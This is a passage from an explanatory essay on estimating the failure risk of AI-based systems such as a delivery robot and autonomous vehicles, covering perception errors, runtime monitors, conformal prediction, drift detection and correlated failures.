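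At 0.0049 errors per input, a classifier would make about 176 errors an hour. A robot that used it could still have a 0.999 chance of running for an hour without failure if no more than one error in 176,000 led to a failure. The share of errors that lead to failure therefore matters as much as the error rate, and that share depends on the situation. In the model from *MTBF Model for AVs* (2022), a missed object causes a vehicle-level failure only if the traffic is potentially dangerous at that moment.

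The risk also depends on how long errors last, which an error rate per frame does not measure. In simulations of a car following another vehicle, *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) found that detecting the vehicle more often prevented collisions only up to a detection frequency of about 75%. The length of the gaps between detections had a much larger effect. Suppose a robot fails if it misses a pedestrian in ten consecutive frames, or one second, and it misses the pedestrian in 10% of the frames that contain one. If the misses are independent, an hour of such frames contains about 0.000003 of these gaps on average. If each miss has a 90% chance of being followed by another, the hour contains about 140, even though the robot still misses the pedestrian in 10% of frames overall.

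*The missing link* (2021) bounds harmful sequences of errors with a formula that can differ between operating conditions. In its example, a car repeatedly misjudges an oncoming vehicle's position, miscalculates its speed and turns left in front of it.

A vehicle can also fail when its perception works. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections* (2025) assumes that the driving policy fails with probability 0.001 after a perception failure and, in one experiment, 10⁻⁶ when perception works. Under these assumptions, perception would have to fail at about one hazard in 1,000 to contribute as much risk as driving failures that occur when perception works. The example shows why an operator can't estimate the vehicle's hourly risk from its camera's error rate alone.

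### Situations that people can name

An operator can't easily tell which real conditions the boxes and cells above correspond to, because they are regions in a space of numbers. Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, use situations such as "rainy night" instead. They count successes and failures separately for each situation and component, and weight the resulting estimates by how often each situation occurs. If the system assigns 80% probability to one situation and 20% to another, a failure adds 0.8 to the first situation's failure count and 0.2 to the second's. With their usual settings, each estimate is the flat-prior forecast for demands, applied to a single situation.

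The method recovered the preset failure rates of eight situations in a simulation of 5,000 cycles. A YOLOv12 object detector was then tested on 10,000 images from BDD100K, a public collection of driving scenes. Recall is the share of people in the images whom the detector found.

| Situation | People present | People detected | Estimated recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| All images pooled | 24,650 | 16,101 | 0.653 |
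| Clear, daytime | 4,242 | 2,758 | 0.650 |
| Rainy, night | 375 | 218 | 0.581 |
| Foggy, dawn or dusk | 22 | 5 | 0.250 |

Foggy scenes are too rare to change the pooled figure much, so that figure would badly mislead a driver in fog. Herd and colleagues conclude that fog needs more data or a restriction on use. The evidence of a real weakness is already fairly strong, since under the flat prior the 95% interval for recall in fog runs from about 0.10 to 0.44, well below 0.65. But that interval treats the 22 people as independent, and several of them may appear in the same picture.

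The prior matters little even here, since changing it from pessimistic to optimistic moves the foggy estimate only from 0.22 to 0.28. Misidentifying the situation matters much more. Herd and colleagues deliberately filed clear-day results under other conditions and found that even small amounts visibly raised the foggy estimate. By their formula, misfiling 1% of the clear-day results would raise it from 0.25 to 0.51, while the stated uncertainty would fall from 0.083 to 0.030. They conclude that such mistakes mainly blur the differences between situations and do not create false precision. That seems too optimistic for a situation with 22 observations.

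The method also treats missing a distant pedestrian the same as missing one directly ahead, and it assumes that the listed situations cover everything the system will encounter. Each yes-or-no condition doubles the number of situations, so ten conditions make 1,024, and the robot's log would provide less than an hour of data for each on average.

### A centreline tracker at NASA

Simulation can supply situations missing from a log. He and Schumann (2024), in *Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System*, studied an uncrewed aircraft that uses a camera to taxi down a runway. A neural network estimates how far the aircraft is from the centreline and which way it is pointing, and a conventional controller steers. Each simulated run takes about three minutes, so they used a statistical model to choose the next test, concentrating on conditions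 near the boundary between safe and unsafe behaviour.

A run counted as successful if the aircraft stayed within 40 feet of the centreline. The success rate was satisfactory in the morning, rose around noon and dropped after 2 p.m. The developers had trained the network only on images from 9 a.m., and in the afternoon the aircraft's shadow on the runway caused it to make errors. A speck of dirt on the lens was harmless in most positions, but in a few it stopped the system from working. A second network performed worse overall but was less sensitive to dirt.

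He and Schumann turned these findings into rules for a runtime monitor. For example, the system may operate only between 9 a.m. and 2:30 p.m., and it must switch to the second network if dirt appears in one of the critical positions. If neither network is suitable, a conventional backup takes over. The monitor tolerates brief violations to avoid constant false alarms, and another rule limits how often the system switches back and forth.

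The result is a set of permitted conditions, without a probability that the next taxi run will succeed. Simulation could provide one, since about 3,000 successful runs under fixed conditions would bound the failure probability at 0.001 per run and take 150 hours of simulator time. But that bound would apply only to the simulated runway. The rules also leave much to judgement, since their time limit allows half an hour of operation after performance starts to drop.

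### Predicting the next few seconds

The methods described so far sort the present situation into a category. A monitor can instead predict the system's future behavior and allow for the usual error of such predictions. Conformal prediction is a statistical technique that sets this allowance without assuming a particular probability distribution. *Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification* (Lindemann, Qin and colleagues, 2022) uses it to predict whether a system will violate a formal requirement.

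Suppose the requirement is that an aircraft stay above 750 metres. Its margin is the lowest altitude it reaches minus 750. The engineers train a model to predict the flight path, then apply it to k other recorded flights. They calculate how much the model overestimated the margin for each flight and sort the results from smallest to largest. The allowance C is the result in position ⌈(k + 1)(1 − δ)⌉. If the predicted margin during a new flight is greater than C, the monitor reports that the requirement will hold.

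This works because the new flight is as likely as any recorded one to have the largest error, the second largest, and so on. Statisticians call such data exchangeable, meaning that reordering them does not change their joint distribution (*Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems*, 2026). The method still works if the prediction model is poor, but C is then large and the monitor seldom gives a positive report.

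Lindemann and colleagues tested this on a simulated F-16 fighter with 5,680 calibration flights and δ = 0.05. The forecast covered two seconds, or 200 steps. The error stayed within the allowance in 96 of 100 test flights, close to the intended 95%, and every flight that the monitor cleared met the requirement. They also tested two lane-keeping controllers in a driving simulator, with only 200 calibration runs for each. The error stayed within the allowance in 95 of 100 test runs for both controllers.

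They also describe a version that sets a separate allowance for each future step, which helps engineers see when and how a violation might happen. Because this version divides δ by the number of steps, it needs at least 3,999 calibration runs to give finite allowances for 200 steps and δ = 0.05, so they could not use it for the cars.

However, the guarantee is an average over all runs, so it may not hold in the present situation. If a tenth of the runs are at night, a monitor whose allowance holds in 99% of daytime runs and 60% of night runs still reaches 95% overall. The failure rate among the runs that the monitor clears can also exceed 5%. At most 5% of all runs are both cleared and unsafe, but if the monitor clears only half of the runs, up to 10% of those could fail without breaking the guarantee.

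Newer variants relax exchangeability, each at a price:

- *Conformalized Signal Temporal Logic Inference under Covariate Shift* (2026) gives more weight to calibration runs that resemble present use, which requires knowing how the mix of inputs has changed.
- *Robust Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification under Distribution Shift* (2023) deals with a changed distribution by making the monitor more cautious. *Conformal Signal Temporal Logic for Robust Reinforcement Learning Control* (2026) explains that the larger allowance preserves the guarantee if the change stays within a limit that the engineer sets in advance.
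- *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios* (2025) adjusts the allowance after each observed error. Its guarantee holds only on average over time, so a run of bad hours can follow a run of good ones.

Acting on a monitor's warnings can also make its calibration unreliable. If the robot brakes at each warning, people around it may behave differently from those in the recorded runs. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* addresses this by bounding how far the system's new behaviour can change the errors.

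*Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) describes two errors a monitor can make: missing a danger and raising a false alarm. A guarantee that limits one does not limit the other. *Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates* (2026), for example, guarantees a limit on false alarms but relies on experiments to show how well its monitor detects violations. A timely warning may still be useful to pilots even without both guarantees, and *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing* (2025) offers a proof of concept for such warnings.

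To forecast a whole hour rather than two seconds with δ = 0.001, an engineer needs at least 999 recorded hours for calibration, which would leave the robot's operator one hour to train the prediction model. Dividing the hour into 1,800 two-second forecasts does not reduce the data needed, because each forecast may then fail with a probability of only 0.001/1,800, which requires 1.8 million calibration windows, or 1,000 hours. The flat prior gave the robot a 1,000/1,001 chance of a clean hour for a similar reason. If 1,001 hours are exchangeable, the next hour has a 1 in 1,001 chance of being the worst of them. Conformal prediction can warn of a particular danger seconds ahead, but it needs as much data as the simpler methods to support a claim about an hour.

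### Splitting the robot's record into day and night

Suppose that 900 of the robot's 1,000 clean hours were in daylight and 100 at night, and that the next hour will be at night. The night hours alone give a 95% upper bound on the failure rate of 2.996/100, or 0.030 per hour. The corresponding lower bound on the probability of a clean hour is 0.970, down from 0.997 with all 1,000 hours, and the flat-prior forecast falls from 0.999 to 0.990. For a daytime hour, using only the daylight records hardly changes the bound.

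The pooled bound of 0.003 remains valid for an hour drawn at random from the same mix of day and night. The operator is asking about tonight, when the risk could be higher even though the robot has not become more dangerous. The bound was always compatible with a robot that never fails by day and fails at a rate of 0.03 by night.

Discarding all the daytime evidence is too strict if the operator has reason to think that nights are not far worse than days. Suppose the night failure rate is at most r times the day rate. Each day hour then counts as at least 1/r of a night hour, so the upper bound on the night rate is 2.996/(100 + 900/r).

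| Night rate compared with day rate | Bound on night failures per hour | Next night hour without failure, at least |
|---|---|---|
| no higher | 0.0030 | 0.997 |
| at most 2 times | 0.0054 | 0.995 |
| at most 5 times | 0.0107 | 0.989 |
| at most 10 times | 0.0158 | 0.984 |
| no known limit | 0.0300 | 0.970 |

A limit on r is often easier to justify than a failure rate. The operator might take it from earlier versions of the robot, from other fleets, or from a simulator that reproduces the difference between day and night even if its absolute failure rates are wrong. If the operator can justify a limit of 2, most of the loss from splitting the record disappears.

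Further splits are worthwhile only where the risk probably differs by a large factor. Separating Tuesdays from Wednesdays would weaken both estimates for no benefit. Ice should probably have its own category, even with only five recorded hours. The operator should choose the categories before looking for failures, because almost any failure looks typical of some situation once its details are known.

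To support a 0.999 claim about night hours using only night data, the robot needs 3,000 hours of night operation without failure. If nights remain a tenth of its work, collecting those hours takes 30,000 hours of operation, or nearly three and a half years of running continuously. If the operator runs it for ten hours every night, it takes 300 nights.

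## Whether the next hour resembles the recorded past

With the robot's record split into day and night, the estimate still depended on tonight's risk being the same as on the nights in the log. All four approaches need a similar assumption, and three kinds of change can make it false. Developers may update the system. The environment may change, as when winter arrives or a building site closes a pavement. Or the system's use may change, for example if the operator sends the robot to a hillier district.

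Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021), in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety*, split the probability of failure per demand by type of demand, much as the cell method did. They write it as q = Σ tᵢqᵢ, where tᵢ is the share of type i and qᵢ is the chance of failing on it. A change of use mainly alters the shares, which the operator can often measure, whereas an update alters the qᵢ, which nobody can observe directly. A shift in the environment can alter either. A wet autumn changes the shares, but if local children start jumping in front of the robot for fun, the chance of failing on a familiar type of demand rises.

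### An update at hour 950

Suppose the developers installed new software after 950 of the robot's 1,000 hours. On the strictest view, the updated robot is a new product with a record of 50 hours. The 95% upper bound on its failure rate is 2.996/50, or 0.06 per hour, so the lower bound on the probability that it runs the next hour without failure falls from 0.997 to 0.94. The flat-prior forecast falls from 0.999 to 50/51, or 0.980.

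Regular updates make this worse. If new software arrives every two weeks, a single robot can run each version for at most 336 hours, so the bound for the next hour can't rise above 0.991. Collecting the 3,000 failure-free hours needed to claim 0.999 would take about nine robots running the same version around the clock until the next update replaced it.

### Discarding old evidence or reusing it

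IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronic systems, accepts operating experience as evidence only if the system and its conditions of use are identical, according to Salako and colleagues, who call this "too Draconian". They agree that after a small change the old record is no longer a sample from the process the assessor wants to predict, but they still consider it relevant evidence because small changes seldom reduce reliability radically. It is hard to determine how much less weight the old record should get.

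The strict rule avoids the need to judge whether a change was small. That judgement is difficult for learned systems because, as Bishop and colleagues point out, machine learning undermines the mature verification methods used for conventional software. An update that improves one part can even make the whole system worse, for example if the remaining errors are the ones the safety monitor is worst at catching.

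The method used for day and night also works here if the operator can justify a firm limit on how much the update raised the robot's failure rate. If the new rate is at most twice the old one, the 950 old hours count as 475, and the bound for the next hour is 0.994. But a firm limit is hard to justify for new software, and the operator is more likely to have a degree of confidence that the update did no harm.

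Suppose this confidence is 90%, and that the operator would otherwise treat the robot as new. A rough forecast for the next hour is 0.9 × 0.999 + 0.1 × 0.980, or 0.997. About two thirds of the remaining risk comes from the 10% chance that the update did harm. Even if the robot had run for a million hours before the update, the forecast would be only 0.998, because those hours don't reduce that 10% chance.

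### The "no worse than before" argument

Engineers have long used the failure history of older machines to assess new ones. Littlewood, Salako and colleagues studied this argument for software in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* (2020). The assessor states a confidence φ that the new situation is no worse than the old one, and uses φ to carry over part of the old evidence.

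Salako and colleagues describe several grounds for such a claim. Developers may have removed known defects, in which case φ depends on how often similar fixes have introduced worse defects. They may have added an independent safety monitor, so that the new system fails only on demands where the old one also failed. Or the old record may come from harder conditions, such as a test track deliberately set up to make difficult situations common. In each case, Salako and colleagues want the remaining doubt to be based on past experience.

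*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* applies the argument to a self-driving car that moves from winter to summer in the same city, with its software unchanged. Let X_A be the probability of failure per driving scenario in winter and X_B the probability in summer. The assessor states three beliefs:

- X_A is at most 0.0001, with 80% confidence.
- X_B is at most 0.0001, with 80% confidence.
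- X_B is no higher than X_A, with 90% confidence.

The third belief is based on the weather and traffic, since adverse scenarios make up 14% of winter driving and 9% of summer driving. These figures support the direction of the claim, but they don't justify 90% rather than 80% or 95%.

Conservative Bayesian inference uses the prior that satisfies all three beliefs and gives the least confidence that X_B is at most 0.001. With 200 failure-free summer scenarios and no winter record, the published confidence is 0.844. Adding 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios raises it to about 0.899. According to the paper, those 1,000 winter scenarios are worth about 120 summer ones.

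These confidence figures seem too high for the three beliefs as stated. The paper omits its proof, but one can test the result with a prior that has only four possibilities:

| Prior weight | X_A (winter) | X_B (summer) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| 0.1 | 0 | just above 0.001 |
| 0.1 | just above 0.001 | the same as X_A |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.0001 |

This prior is consistent with all three beliefs. It gives a confidence of 0.827 without the winter record and 0.847 with it, so 0.844 and 0.899 can't be the lowest possible values. With this prior, the winter record still raises confidence, but by 0.020 rather than the published 0.055.

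### Why old evidence stops helping

The published gain levels off as the winter record grows, but confidence under the four-way prior eventually falls. It drops to 75.5% after 10,000 clean winter scenarios, below the 80% that the assessor started with. This happens because a very long clean record makes it likely that the car was almost perfect in winter, and in this prior that is the car that gets worse in summer.

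Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini (2022) had already found this effect in *Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation* and proposed a stronger belief that prevents it. They call it unconditional improvement, meaning that whatever the true value of X_A, there is a probability φ that X_B is no higher. Adding a safety monitor can justify this belief, because the monitor should remove some failures whether the original system is good or bad. Having a better team build a replacement from scratch does not justify it, because even if that team usually produces better systems, the new system may well be worse than the old one if the old one turns out to be exceptionally good.

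Under unconditional improvement, more old evidence never reduces confidence, but there is a ceiling. With an unlimited clean record from before the change and n clean scenarios after it, the confidence that X_B is at most p approaches

φ(1 − ε)ⁿ / (φ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − φ)(1 − p)ⁿ)

where ε is the low failure probability in the assessor's first two beliefs. With no new scenarios, this is simply φ. For the values in the winter example, the ceiling is 0.90 at the start of summer and 0.915 after 200 scenarios. Reaching 0.95 would take about 830 new scenarios without failure, however long the winter record was.

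For the robot, an added monitor could justify the stronger belief about collisions, but not about stranded deliveries, which it may make more common.

### Describing the conditions of use

To claim that summer is easier than winter, an engineer needs a description of both. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) proposes a way to write an operational profile for something as varied as a railway line. The engineer lists the things that can occur, such as signals, weather and people, and divides each of their properties into a few classes. Every combination of classes needs a probability, but there are too many combinations to fill in by hand. So the engineer specifies only how common each class is on its own and how the properties depend on each other, for example that fewer pedestrians are out in the rain. An algorithm then computes the probabilities of the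 combinations.

Wiesbrock would ideally subdivide the classes until the system is equally likely to fail on any two cases in the same class, but he admits that this is hardly possible with realistic resources. He advises making the model as fine as resources allow, because he considers a rough profile better than none.

The total variation distance measures how far apart two profiles are when they use the same categories. It is half the sum of the absolute differences between their shares in each category. It is 0 for identical profiles and 1 if no category occurs in both. When icy kerbs went from 2% to 20% of the robot's kerbs, the distance was 0.18.

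Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware Measurement of Scenario Suite Representativeness for Autonomous Systems*, report the distance as an interval because nobody knows the real profile exactly. Their example sorts an invented set of 1,600 test scenarios into 32 categories, defined by five two-way factors such as day or night and highway or urban road. The assessor's initial belief about real conditions is given the weight of 5 to 20 observations. The resulting distance is between 0.001 and 0.005, and they call the test set highly representative.

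The small distance in the example illustrates the arithmetic but doesn't show that the method can confirm a good match from independent data. The distance shrinks in proportion to the weight of the initial belief and would be zero if that belief had no weight. It follows this pattern only if the supposed observations of real conditions have exactly the same mix as the test set.

Even a true distance of 0.005 may be too large for a strict claim. If each category's failure probability stays the same, the overall failure probability can rise by up to the distance multiplied by the difference between the highest and lowest category failure probabilities. A system that always fails in some rare category could therefore have a failure probability 0.005 higher than estimated from its tests, which is five times the 0.001 allowed by a claim of 0.999.

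### Reweighting the record

If only the shares of each kind of input have changed, an analyst can correct for this by reweighting the recorded results. Wiesbrock imagines a classifier that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. One tester tries it on 900 cats and 100 dogs and reports an accuracy of 94%. Another uses 100 cats and 900 dogs and reports 86%. Germany has about four cats for every three dogs, so the accuracy there is 4/7 × 95% + 3/7 × 85%, or 90.7%. Either tester would have got this figure by weighting the cat and dog results by those shares.

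The correction reduces precision, and Wiesbrock notes that the analyst must recalculate the significance of the results. The second tester's estimate for cats is based on only 100 pictures but now makes up more than half of the total. By the usual variance formula, that tester's 1,000 pictures give about as much precision as 465 pictures drawn at random in Germany, and the first tester's give about as much as 335.

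A log without failures needs a different correction, because reweighting zero failures still gives zero. Suppose the robot, which ran for 900 hours by day and 100 by night, will now spend half its time on each. Its record is consistent with no failures by day and a failure rate of 0.030 per hour by night, which would give a rate of 0.015 under the new mix. In general, the analyst multiplies the original bound on the failure rate by the largest ratio of a category's new share to its recorded share, here 50% to 10%, or 5. The lower bound on the probability of running without failure for an hour drawn from the new mix is then 0.985.

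By the same rule, reweighting fails if the robot will spend 1% of its time on cobbled streets and has never been on one, because the ratio is infinite and the record gives no bound. The operator then needs test hours on cobbles or an argument that cobbles are no more difficult for the robot than the surfaces in the log.

### Drift tests that allow continuous checking

Some changes are unannounced, so operators also monitor results for drift. A conventional statistical test is designed to be run once. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, simulated repeating such a test as data arrive. The false-alarm rate quickly exceeded the intended 10%, because each run is another chance for a false alarm. Dividing the 10% among all the runs keeps the overall rate within that limit but makes real changes much harder to detect.

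One test keeps its statistical guarantee however often the analyst checks the results. It computes an upper limit on the error rate before deployment and a lower limit on the average error rate since, with the lower limit constructed to hold at all times simultaneously. The test raises an alarm when the lower limit exceeds the upper one by more than a chosen tolerance, so changes that do no harm do not trigger it. In one experiment, a network trained on clear images kept its performance in light fog, and only the heaviest of three fog levels reliably raised the alarm.

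In *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift*, Timans, Verma and colleagues (2025) monitor the current error rate instead of the average since deployment, because a long good period can keep the average low after the current rate has risen. Their test tracks the wealth of an imaginary gambler who starts with one unit and bets that the error rate is above its permitted level ε. After each result z, which is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise, the gambler's wealth is multiplied by 1 + λ(z − ε), where λ is the size of the bet. If the error rate never exceeds ε, the bets are at best fair, and the chance that the wealth ever reaches 1/δ is at most δ. An operator who accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm therefore raises the alarm when the wealth reaches 20.

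For the robot, with ε at 0.001 failures per hour and λ chosen to suit a rate of 0.01, each failure multiplies the wealth by 10 and each hour without a failure reduces it by 0.9%. If the rate has risen tenfold, the alarm takes about 280 hours on average, and by then the robot has usually failed two or three times. If the rate has only doubled and λ is chosen to suit that, the alarm takes roughly 8,000 hours.

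A late change takes even longer to detect because, as Timans and colleagues explain, the test must first overcome the evidence from the good period. After 1,000 clean hours, the robot's gambler would have only about 0.0001 units left, and the average delay for the tenfold jump would grow to about 900 hours. One remedy is to start a new test every hour and act on the first alarm, but then the 5% guarantee no longer applies. With the threshold still at 20, the operator can count on an average of only 20 hours between false alarms. Guaranteeing an average of a year requires a threshold of 8,760, and the delay is then about 700 hours.

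*Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection* (2026) describes the same choice in general terms: limiting the probability of a false alarm often delays detection more than limiting how frequently false alarms occur. Comparing recent data with a moving window of slightly older data also has a drawback. According to *Nonparametric Change-Point Detection for Modern Data* (2026), both windows eventually contain only data from after the change, and a detector that keeps no earlier evidence may then miss it.

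Another obstacle is that these tests require labels showing which outputs were wrong. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) reduces the need for human labels by using a second model to label most of the data and a few true labels to correct that model's bias. In its experiments, the monitor received one true label and 15 unlabelled inputs at each step.

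| Task | Error rate passes the limit | Alarm, true labels only | Alarm, with added model labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images with growing noise | step 600 | about step 800 | about step 760 |
| Language model given harder questions | step 280 | about step 530 | about step 500 |

The added labels shorten the delay by 30 or 40 steps, but it is still 160 steps in one case and 220 in the other. The default setting allows a 25% chance of a false alarm, and a stricter setting would lengthen the delays.

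If an automated judge decides what counts as an error, a change in the recorded error rate may come from drift in the judge rather than in the system. *Who Drifted* (2026) tests for drift in the judge separately. On one dataset, its betting test detected a slight increase in the judge's leniency in 97% of runs, compared with 8% for a conventional detector. Both kept false alarms within the permitted rate. *The Premise Is the Problem* (2026) notes that when a model keeps adapting after deployment, its successive scores can depend on each other, which violates the assumption behind some monitors.

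### What can change within an hour

Gradual drift has little effect on a short forecast, because even a failure rate that doubles over a month rises by only about 0.1% in an hour. The danger is drift that has already happened unnoticed. An operator whose monitor has raised no alarm can't rule out a tenfold increase in the failure rate that began last week, because the test would typically need longer than that to detect it. Timans and colleagues state that their method gives no assurance about future risk when conditions may shift.

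Sudden changes are different because they can arrive and cause a failure within the same hour. The forecast already accounts for those in the record. If rain began during 60 of the robot's 1,000 hours, the forecast includes rain at that frequency, and another shower doesn't count as drift. The forecast leaves out changes that the log has never contained, such as the robot's first snow or a faulty map update. If one hour in 250 brings such a change, and the robot then has a 10% chance of failing before the hour ends, this adds 0.0004 to the 0.001 risk from the flat prior, an increase of 40%. The one-in-250 rate and the 10% chance are both guesses, and a log without such changes can't improve them much.

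The operator can prevent some of these changes instead of estimating them. Installing updates only between forecasts keeps the software fixed for the hour, unless the robot relies on an outside service, such as a language model, that its provider may change without notice. The operator can also refuse unfamiliar routes and call the robot back when snow is expected. With these precautions, the old record applies to a larger share of the hours the robot runs.

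## Whether failures are independent of one another

The calculations so far have mostly treated each hour, trip or decision as independent of the one before. In AI systems, one outcome often depends on the last, so 1,000 hours without failure may provide less evidence than 1,000 independent hours would, even if nothing about the robot or its surroundings changes.

Perception errors often persist from one frame to the next. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes a false detection about 25 metres ahead of a moving car that lasted 19 seconds, or 39 frames. Counting each frame separately would record this one problem as 39 errors. Goševa-Popstojanova and Trivedi (2000), in *Effects of Failure Correlation on Software in Operation*, give two other reasons why failures may not be independent. Similar demands tend to arrive close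 together, and a failure can damage the software's internal state, which makes the next run more likely to fail. Failures can also be linked because bad weather lasts for hours and robots in a fleet share the same software, maps and servers.

### Clustered failures leave more clean hours

Suppose failures occur at an average rate of λ per hour but arrive in groups of c. The groups then arrive at a rate of λ/c per hour, and the probability of an hour without failure is exp(−λ/c) instead of exp(−λ). The robot's earlier version failed 10 times in 1,000 hours. At that rate, it has a 79% chance of a day without failure if its failures are independent, and a 95% chance if they come in groups of five.

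Goševa-Popstojanova and Trivedi reach the opposite conclusion, that assuming independence is too optimistic when failures cluster. They hold a different quantity fixed, the chance of failing after a success, so clustering adds failures. If a program has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing on the run after a success, and half of its failures lead straight to another, the average gap between failures is about 500 runs, compared with 1,000 if failures are independent. But after a success, its chance of completing the next 1,000 runs without failure is 37% with or without clustering. The extra failures matter to someone who pays for each repair, but they don't change when the first failure is likely to come.

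### A clean record may come from one good spell

Clustering also makes a clean log weaker evidence about the average failure rate. If failures come in groups of five, 1,000 clean hours give an upper limit of 0.003 groups per hour, which is 0.015 failures per hour. The forecast for the next hour depends on the rate of groups, so the two effects cancel and the robot's lower bound stays at 0.997. The bound holds only if a group is as likely to begin in the next hour as in any other.

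Suppose instead that whatever makes the robot fail lasts all day, so that every hour of a given day has the same outcome. The 1,000 hours then amount to about 40 independent trials, one per day. The 95% upper bound on the chance of failure on a given day is 1 − 0.05^(1/40), or about 7%, which replaces the bound of 0.3% per hour.

The forecast for a whole day barely changes, because the record alone already gave a lower bound of 0.93 for 24 hours. But all of a new day's risk may now be in its first hour, so the lower bound for that hour also drops to 0.93. If the system gets through that hour without failing, there is almost no risk for the rest of the day. Claiming a 0.999 probability of success for the first hour would require about 3,000 days without a failure.

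Most conditions are less rigid than this. Statisticians often describe partly linked data by an effective sample size, the number of independent observations that would be about as informative:

effective hours = total hours / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here m is the number of hours in a stretch and ρ is the correlation between the outcomes of two hours in the same stretch. With m = 25 and ρ = 0.1, the robot's 1,000 hours are equivalent to about 294 independent hours, and the lower bound on the probability that the next hour passes without failure is roughly 0.990. With ρ = 1, they are equivalent to 40. The operator can't estimate ρ from a log without failures, because every hour in it has the same outcome.

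The conclusions a dataset supports can depend on which unit is treated as independent. Patel and Jung (2026), in *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis*, tested whether a laser-based car detector stayed within an error limit when conditions changed. When they treated each frame as independent, the data showed that the detector broke some limits in rain and at long distance. When they counted whole recorded sequences instead, neither of their two public datasets had enough sequences to confirm that the detector stayed within any limit, and neither showed that it had broken one. They consider the sequence the right unit because frames within a recording depend on each other.

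### Adding doubt about independence

An assessor may think that outcomes are probably independent without being sure. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, include this doubt in the calculation. Their model has two unknowns: q, the average probability of failure per demand, and v, the probability that another failure follows a failure. The probability of n demands without failure is

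(1 − q)(1 − h)^(n − 1), where h = (1 − v)q/(1 − q)

and h is the chance that a failure follows a success. If v = q, the outcomes are independent and the formula reduces to (1 − q)^n. If v is higher, failures cluster, and so do successes. With q = 0.001, the chance of 1,000 clean demands is 37% under independence, 90% if v = 0.9 and 99.9% if v = 1.

When v = 1, the system either handles every demand or fails every one, so further testing adds no information. Salako and Zhao point out that a system with q just above 0.0001 could then have a 0.9999 chance of passing any number of tests.

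In one of their examples, the assessor gives a 5% probability to positive correlation and 5% to negative correlation, where failures and successes tend to alternate. They use conservative Bayesian inference to find the lowest confidence the assessor could have in q ≤ 0.0001, a target from the Sizewell B nuclear power station. This confidence grows almost as fast at first as it would under independence, then peaks and falls towards zero. They prove that this happens whenever the assessor gives positive correlation any probability at all, while negative correlation makes no visible difference.

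A very small doubt about independence can invalidate a reliability claim. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) considers a system that passes 100,000 tests. The values below come from the paper's formula, with 70% prior confidence that q is at most 0.00001, the value that reproduces the paper's published bound under independence.

| Probability given to positive correlation | 99% upper bound on q |
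|---|---|
| 0 | 0.000047 |
| 0.1% | 0.000052 |
| 0.2% | 0.000062 |
| 0.25% | 0.000080 |
| 0.35% | 0.26 |

Salako and Zhao give the last bound as 0.1 instead of 0.26, but neither figure is useful. The bound jumps when the assessor's doubt about independence reaches about 0.26%. A claim made with 99% confidence leaves a total of only 1% for all the ways it could be wrong, and no number of failure-free tests can rule out a system whose successes are perfectly correlated. Assuming independence is therefore harmless here for an assessor who is at least 99.8% sure of it, but few assessors could justify being that sure. At 95% confidence, the doubt could reach about 1.4% before the bound jumped.

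### Why confidence rises and then falls

In August 2026, Salako and Muhammad found the same reversal with a more detailed model, in a paper mainly about missing failure types. In their model, a car's safety monitor can decide correctly, raise a false alarm or miss a danger. The outcomes form a Markov chain, so each may depend on the one before. As correct decisions accumulated, the worst-case confidence that the monitor fails on at most 1% of decisions rose at first, but with any doubt about independence it eventually fell towards zero. The fall came later if the assessor started with more confidence in the monitor and in independence.

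A simplified robot shows why. Suppose the assessor considers only three possibilities:

- With 90% probability, the robot is good and fails once in 10,000 hours, independently.
- With 9% probability, it is bad and fails once in 100 hours, independently.
- With 1% probability, it is fragile: it never fails in the conditions it has been in so far, but always fails in others, which make up 1% of its possible working conditions and last a very long time once they begin.

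| Clean hours | Confidence that the robot is good |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 100 | 95% |
| 1,000 | 98.8% |
| 10,000 | 97% |
| 50,000 | 38% |
| 100,000 | 0.4% |

The first 1,000 hours without a failure practically rule out the bad robot, so confidence rises. But a good robot should fail about five times in 50,000 hours. If the robot being observed hasn't failed at all by then, the fragile robot becomes the better explanation, because it would run without failing for as long as the favourable conditions lasted.

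Most people would consider another explanation, that the robot fails even less often than once in 10,000 hours. The worst-case prior leaves this out because the assessor never gave it a probability. If the assessor does allow for a faultless system, the confidence no longer falls to zero, but with prior probabilities of 5% for positive correlation and 70% for no faults, Salako and Zhao's formula still limits it to about 93%. That 70% is higher than an assessor could justify for most learned systems.

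A few failures can also help, because they show that the outcomes aren't perfectly correlated. A perfectly correlated system would have failed every time or never. Salako and Zhao find that confidence can then eventually approach certainty, but only after the system has operated for much longer. But if the assessor's initial belief in positive correlation is too strong, isolated failures leave the worst-case confidence permanently at zero.

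The reversal matters less than it seems for forecasting the next hour. All of these results concern the average failure probability, and Salako and Zhao suggest studying whether forecasts of failure-free operation are as sensitive to correlation. In the example above, they are less sensitive. The forecast for the next hour keeps improving even as confidence that the robot is the good one falls sharply, because the fragile robot will also run without failure if conditions stay the same. The operator then mainly needs to know whether conditions are about to change.

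### Are rare failures nearly independent?

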